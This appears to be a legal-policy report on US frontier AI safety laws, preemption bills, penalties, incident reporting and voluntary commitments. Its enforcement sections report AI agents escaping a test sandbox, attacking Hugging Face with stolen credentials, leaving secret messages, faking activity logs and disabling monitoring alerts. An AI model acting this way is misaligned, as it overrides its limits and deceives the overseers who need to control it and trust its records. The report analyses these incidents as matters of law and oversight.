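The first option, read literally, required a developer only to agree to the European rules, not to follow them. The second would have rewarded a kind of testing agreement that earns a developer no credit under the act Illinois passed. The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar safety framework. A company already following California's law might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois without doing any more safety work.

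Supporters of a shield can argue that a clear rule gives companies a reason to publish their safety plans. This argument is weak for large developers, because California already requires them to publish those plans. A stronger argument is that a single disaster could bankrupt a developer. But the bill didn't replace the lost lawsuits with insurance or a compensation fund, so victims would have borne the cost.

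OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill has not become law. The safety act that did pass contains no shield.

### Shields for certified developers and for auditors

Under early versions of California's SB 813, a developer whose model was certified by a state-approved private body would have had either a defense or a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An injured person can try to rebut a presumption, so the version with the presumption would have left more room for a lawsuit than SB 3444's immunity.

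SB 813's protection also depended less on the developer's own promises, because someone else had to approve the model. But it could have applied to everyday injuries as well as disasters, and a developer could have looked for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the protection before passing the bill, so an approved audit is now only evidence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would instead protect auditors. It would bar lawsuits against a licensed verification organization over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the organization's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

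The practical reason for this is that a small firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment couldn't survive a claim for $1 billion, and might not take the job. The drawback is that a careless assessor would have little to fear from its victims. Federal officials could still revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

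### Other legal duties stay in force

The safety act that Illinois passed takes the opposite approach to SB 3444. Its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and it doesn't limit existing rights or remedies. A company that follows its framework perfectly can still be negligent, break a contract or violate a consumer protection law.

If the pathogen in the example killed 300 people after the company passed its Illinois audit, the victims' families couldn't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can. They could still bring an ordinary negligence case. The company would probably offer the clean audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the families might use its published framework to argue that it had foreseen the danger. The act doesn't specify how much weight a court should give either document.

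The same principle applies between states. A developer that reports an incident to California on the tenth day has met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. It can file the same report everywhere, but it has to meet the earliest deadline.

### What signing the EU code of practice does

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful ones to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code describes in much more detail how companies can meet these requirements.

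A provider that signs the code and follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is weaker than deemed compliance, because it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies but doesn't establish that it does. The AI Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European standards, to the extent that those standards cover the duty in question.

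Signing the EU code has no direct effect under the three state laws. Their deemed-compliance clauses apply only to federal documents, so a company sued in Illinois can't use its signature as a defense.

The voluntary European code can still have an indirect effect. Each state requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards. If a company promises in its framework to follow the code's procedures for evaluating models, state law requires it to keep that promise, and an attorney general could sue if it doesn't. A company that says only that it "draws on" the code would be much safer. Falsely claiming to follow the code could also violate the state bans on misleading statements, if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

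### What the December 2025 executive order can do

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denies states with "onerous" AI rules the federal broadband program money that is not used to build networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

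The order doesn't invalidate any state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but a president can't create a new ban on state legislation by order alone. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument since the order came out. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and money.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission's theory is right, it applies poorly to the three frontier laws, because the commission polices deceptive business practices and those laws also ban misleading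 statements.

The lawsuits so far have instead targeted Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The replacement relies on notices and, according to EPIC, removes many safety and testing requirements. A state may weaken a law under pressure even if the legal challenge is unsound.

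The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. Because there is no federal statute on the subject, it would probably have to rely on constitutional arguments, such as that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily or force companies to speak. No court has ruled on those arguments as applied to these laws, so developers have to treat the laws as valid.

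### The draft Great American AI Act

Congress could preempt the state laws by statute, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a narrower proposal called the Great American AI Act.

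The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates AI model development. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies offer or use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the three frontier laws to be affected most. It also notes that development and use are hard to separate. For example, a chatbot law that regulates what a company offers to children might require the company to train its model differently.

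In return, the draft would create federal versions of many state duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish frameworks, and all covered developers would have to report critical safety incidents. Federal officials would license independent verification organizations, and each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

These organizations would check whether the developer complied with the law, as an Illinois auditor will. They would also judge whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate, which the Illinois audit mostly doesn't cover. The draft would therefore suspend the only state audit requirement and replace it with a more demanding one. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little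 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Some developers would have fewer duties under the draft than they do now, because it covers only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have no frontier duties, and the states couldn't enforce even their basic tier against it during the three years.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. The table compares the bill's provisions on audits and preemption with the draft's.

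| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance | By a licensed organization, every six months | By an independent auditor, every year |
| Check on whether safeguards are adequate | By the same organization, for large developers | By a licensed organization, only for very large developers |
| State rules displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting |
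| Length of preemption | Three years | No time limit |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Attorneys general from states that opt in could help enforce the federal rules, even if their own states' laws no longer applied.

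The bill's preemption clause has at least two serious ambiguities. One is the phrase "new substantive obligations", which describes what state laws may no longer impose on developers, whether by adoption or enforcement. If it covers only duties that states create after the bill passes, as it could, the three existing laws would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three as examples of the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to preempt them. But a court would start with the bill's text and would have to give the word "new" some meaning.

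The other problem is that the bill doesn't make clear whether it would also stop states from requiring safety reports for models below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The clause refers to disclosures about "an AI model" and covers developers of any size, which suggests that it would. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, which suggests that it wouldn't. This affects whether California could extend its reporting rules to models above 10^25 operations, as the proposed ASSURE Act would. The federal government couldn't easily cover those models itself, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

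Some state duties would probably remain in force on either reading. The bill's list of subjects where it displaces state law doesn't include whistleblower protection or filing a statement of who owns a company. The duty to follow a framework is less certain to remain, because the list covers disclosing safety practices and having outsiders check them but doesn't clearly cover carrying them out.

Trahan has since proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to a November 19 summary described by Broadband Breakfast. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before then.

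Under a federal floor, officials would have to decide whether to compare state and federal law duty by duty or as a whole. Illinois might have a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but a less demanding audit. If a court compared the laws duty by duty, Illinois could keep its deadline but lose its audit requirement. If the court compared them as a whole, it would have to decide which law was more protective overall, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

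Deemed compliance would become much more useful if federal law set a floor. The Illinois act would remain in force, and a developer could ask to satisfy it by following the federal law, provided that law met the state's conditions on incident reporting and audits. Full preemption would leave no state duty to satisfy.

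## Penalties, detection and the first enforcement disputes

Under all three state laws, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for violations, and each law caps what the attorney general can win. Customers, rivals and victims can't sue over violations, although safety staff in California can sue over retaliation.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
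| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

New York's caps come from the act as amended in March 2026. Some accounts give caps of $10 million and $30 million, which come from the version Governor Hochul first signed. California's cap is $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, and it doesn't rise for repeat offenders.

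### What a breach can cost

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales, for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can face these penalties. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, it is about 0.003%, or less than 18 minutes of sales.

Suppose a company needs two more weeks to finish a safeguard promised in its framework, and its new model will bring in $2 million a day. Waiting would cost the company $28 million in sales. Releasing the model immediately would cost at most $3 million in penalties for that breach, if all three attorneys general sued and each won the maximum for a first violation, so the company has a financial incentive to release it.

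Other legislators tied penalties to the size of the project or the company. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a $140 million training run could have cost up to $14 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models, or up to $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

The total penalty in each state depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which none of the three laws defines. Suppose a company releases a model without a promised filter, states in its transparency report that the filter is on, repeats the claim in an interview, and skips a quarterly risk summary. These look like four violations, which would carry penalties of up to $4 million in California. New York and Illinois could each impose up to $10 million if the last three count as "subsequent" violations, but up to $4 million if a violation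 is subsequent only after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

An attorney general might also argue that each day without the filter is a new violation. On that reading, 90 days would cost up to $268 million in Illinois. The text suggests otherwise, because the drafters set a penalty "for each day" for missing disclosure statements but did not use that wording for the main penalty.

A lawsuit can hurt a company beyond the capped penalty. The attorney general could obtain internal emails and test results, and customers such as banks might reconsider their contracts. These risks probably deter a company that sells itself on safety more than the penalty does, but they are a weaker deterrent for a developer whose customers don't care about safety.

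### Duties that carry no penalty

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires "a frontier developer" of any size to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section begins "A large frontier developer that fails". The act defines the two terms separately and uses both throughout, so a court is unlikely to treat the difference as a drafting error. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue that lost control of a model, learned that someone was injured and did not report the incident would therefore owe no civil penalty under the act.

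Other laws still apply to that laboratory. If it told customers that its models had never caused an injury, the attorney general could sue under the Illinois consumer fraud statute. Silence would be harder to challenge, because the state would have to show that customers were entitled to the information. The gap affects few companies today, since not many developers with less than $500 million in revenue can pay for a qualifying training run.

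Some duties of large developers carry no penalty. The Illinois penalty section lists missing or inadequate documents, false statements, skipped audits, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. It leaves out retaliation against whistleblowers, so an employee fired for reporting a danger would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### Incident reports

Developers ordinarily have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, as Brookings notes, and 72 hours in the other two states. In an emergency, the deadline is 24 hours, and an Illinois developer must notify the authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, as well as file the ordinary report.

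In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a company doesn't notice an escaped model for ten days, it still has 72 hours after the discovery to report it. A company that monitors its models badly therefore has less to report, unless its framework promises better monitoring.

The report contains only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain description. Members of the public can also file reports, which matters when the victim notices an attack before the developer does. Illinois officials must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review the public's.

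The public won't see these reports. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and its emergency agency will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting by January 1, 2029. Illinois developers must send each report to both that agency and the attorney general. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state's attorney general would see a report of a possible violation only if the office's staff passed it on.

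New York is creating a more specialized office to receive developers' incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statements. Because the same staff will receive all three, they could notice when an incident contradicts what a company has written about its safeguards. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and since 2017 has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The office can also write rules, and the agencies in California and Illinois have no comparable power.

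However, the office has much less power than the department's bank supervisors. A bank can lose its license for misleading the department, but frontier developers are not licensed. The office can penalize a company for a missing or false disclosure statement, but only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework or failing to report an incident.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

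Employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test or turned off a safeguard. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whom the Illinois act defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

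A researcher who runs weapons tests is clearly covered, but a salesperson who hears that a customer persuaded the company to turn off a filter is not. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that AI agents have been deleting their logs is a harder case, because coverage depends on whether handling such risks is part of the engineer's job.

The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 53's final wording leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, to the government. Most staff still lack protection for reporting a serious danger that is legal, and contractors have even less protection.

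New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety. A contractor may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

The Illinois act protects reports to officials, to managers and to colleagues who have authority to investigate, but not leaks to journalists. Each quarter, large developers must also share reports made through their anonymous internal channel with officers and directors, except those accused in a given report.

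### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group that compared OpenAI's documents with its conduct. The group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

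OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards against deceiving developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its internal safety advisory group had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model.

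The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

A court would have to interpret an unclear promise that a company wrote for itself. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favor the Midas Project. But when a law imposes penalties, they often read it in the defendant's favor. If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the safety report probably wouldn't excuse it, because a company changes its framework by publishing a revised version with a justification, not by making a statement in another document.

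OpenAI would have at least two further defenses. First, the legally required framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-5.3-Codex. Second, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the High classification as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. A penalty on these facts might discourage companies from classifying models cautiously.

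OpenAI might argue today that its Preparedness Framework is not the framework the law required, since it has published a separate legal framework. That defense would have been weak in February, because the separate framework did not appear until May and the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California does not appear to have announced any penalty, settlement or formal inquiry under SB 53. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

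### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

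OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the break-in with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | The break-in | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No |
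| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

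Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, a late amendment limited some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

Whether the deception provision applies is harder to decide. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the agents were taking a test, but one that measured hacking ability. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, the test wasn't designed to elicit it and the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that the models had used more than 10^26 operations. No court has considered either point.

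A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because these agents were doing work for the company, the exclusion for tests would be harder to invoke.

Anthropic's cyber policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models reached real organizations' systems because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models believed they were still in the exercise, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A model that is mistaken about where it is hasn't deceived its developer,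 so these cases seem to fall outside the definition.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose confidential information, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act has since addressed the subject.

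Without a mandatory report, the public relied on what OpenAI chose to release and let outsiders study. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May but limited the two groups to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

### California's suit against OpenAI

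On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53 itself.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

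OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out for a common problem, but that doesn't answer the claim that its assurances were false.

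The older laws have practical advantages for the state. They don't depend on a computing threshold or on the definition of a critical safety incident. They also let a judge order a company to change how it works, and Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a capped payment.

The Unfair Competition Law can also bring far larger penalties. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A judge has discretion over both the number of violations and the amount, so the total for OpenAI can't be predicted, but with many millions of users it could easily exceed SB 53's $1 million.

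SB 53 could still apply indirectly in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on a violation of another statute. If one of the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke was its published framework, the same facts might also support a claim under SB 53.

The nuisance claim looks less certain than the deception claim. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a clean river. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organizations, which could sue for themselves, and that the attack is over. The state replies that continued testing of the same kind threatens anyone with a computer on the internet. California courts have accepted nuisance claims over lead paint but have little experience applying the doctrine to software.

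### Consumer law and broken promises

Private groups are trying the same route. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue, but the Unfair Competition Law does if they have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. That requirement is a serious obstacle for advocacy groups, though the California Supreme Court eased it somewhat in 2023 by ruling that an organization can count staff time it diverted to respond to the practice.

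States without a frontier AI law can still use their consumer protection statutes. On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI, saying it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve documents on the break-in and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking. The letter can't force OpenAI to stop the testing, but destroying relevant documents after receiving it could bring sanctions in a later lawsuit.

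Laws against deceptive business practices can apply to voluntary promises because they cover what a business tells its customers, whether or not any law required the statement. Under the federal version, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's decisions. Most state versions are similar.

Suppose a developer not covered by any of the three frontier laws advertises that every model it sells has a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. It removes the filter in March but leaves the claim on its website until June. During those months, the false claim could have misled a hospital that chose the product partly for its safety. A state could sue over the false claim without showing that anyone misused the model.

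The state has a harder case if the company promised only that it "will" install the filter by March and then missed the date. A broken promise isn't automatically deceptive. The state would usually need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it went on advertising it after abandoning the plan. If the company announces in February that it has dropped the plan, there is probably no deception afterward.

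Under the frontier laws, by contrast, a developer that breaks its framework violates the law, and the state doesn't have to prove that the promise mattered to a customer. This difference is important for catastrophic risks because someone who pays $20 a month for help with email may never have read the company's policy on biological weapons. The company could then argue that the policy didn't affect the purchase.

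Federal enforcement is also slow to produce fines. The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A seven-year delay is long for the AI industry, where a model can be out of date in months.

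These deception rules are hard to apply to a developer that promises nothing. The nuisance claim in California's suit could still apply to such a developer, because it depends on the danger to the public rather than on the company's statements.

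## Can voluntary commitments replace statutory duties?

Some opponents of the state laws say legislators are only forcing companies to do what they already do. For voluntary promises to replace legal duties, four claims would have to be true:

- Leading developers already do what the law would require.
- They will go on doing it when competition makes it expensive.
- Outsiders can tell whether they are doing it.
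- A statute adds cost or rigidity without adding safety.

The argument for voluntary commitments is most persuasive on timing. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long argued that technology changes faster than legislatures can respond, and that codes, standards and private commitments can fill much of the gap. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a frontier model is safe. A legislature that wrote detailed rules in 2024 would probably have made mistakes, and companies might have spent years complying with them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than avoiding lawsuits, and use one approach in countries with different legal systems.

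TechNet, an industry group, objected in Illinois that auditors would have no agreed standards to apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest developers, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

Supporters can also explain why a company would keep a promise that no court enforces. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" driven by hiring. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. But the same essay also outlines new legislation, and the companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

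### Do developers already do what the law would require?

Wang and colleagues checked how well 16 companies had kept their eight commitments to the White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest at 13%.

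That average understates how well the relevant companies did, because many of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are unlikely to train a frontier model. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include nearly every signatory that the state laws might cover, averaged 74%. Scores were worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it would also score zero. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated media because they had nothing to label. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

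The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. The eight also include France's Mistral AI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that did appear against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. The median total was 18%. The table shows both sets of scores for the companies most relevant to the state laws, along with two smaller developers.

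| Company | White House promises with public evidence, 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |

The framework scores look poor partly because the benchmark is demanding. Nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. They also graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third.

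A framework that scores 18% could still satisfy the state laws, which set no standard of quality. So the claim that leading developers already did what the law requires is largely true of publishing a framework. It's less true of reporting on each model:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental.
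- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. A card followed in August.

The state laws would treat these cases differently. OpenAI's explanation would still work if GPT-4.1 was below the computing threshold. Google's would be weaker, because a large developer's report is due once outsiders can use a covered model, whatever the company calls the release. Google could argue that the public was helping to evaluate the model, but that exception fits a small group of testers much better than a release to anyone with a Google account.

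### Do promises survive competition?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed one of the AI industry's best-known voluntary commitments from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them.

The promise had already weakened. Williams and Freund trace the history of its escape clause about competitors, which originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Earlier versions began with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could lower, but the 2026 version begins with weaker ones that Anthropic will raise if rivals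 raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Its danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
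- Federal action on AI safety had been slower than it had hoped.
- Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".
- If a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. That is a fair defense of Anthropic, but it also undermines the case for relying on promises. If a company can maintain a safeguard only when its rivals adopt it too, it needs some way to bind them, and a voluntary policy can't do that.

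Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Meta's 2025 framework applied its strictest threshold only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall outside that category if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

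Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they could lower standards across the industry. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests. The first lowers its rate to 90% to avoid blocking legitimate biologists. The second drops to 95%, which is still better than the first. The third then points out that neither rival meets 99% and drops to 93%. None has broken its framework, but even the safest model now lets through five times as many dangerous requests as before.

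*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on how frameworks change. It compares 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are included, those 230 changes make up a little under half of the total.

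These figures warrant some caution. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, although excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. The other coders were all Claude models, which Anthropic makes, and nobody besides Zhu checked the results by hand.

Company leaders themselves have come to doubt that voluntary commitments are enough. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The paper also cites an estimate that Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company with commitments on that scale will find it hard to forgo revenue for long.

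### Promises that companies kept

Companies have also kept some demanding voluntary commitments. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, as its policy required, and kept them when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own biological weapons filters. Anthropic had set that goal with only "moderate confidence", so it was not an easy target chosen for show, though the company assessed the result itself.

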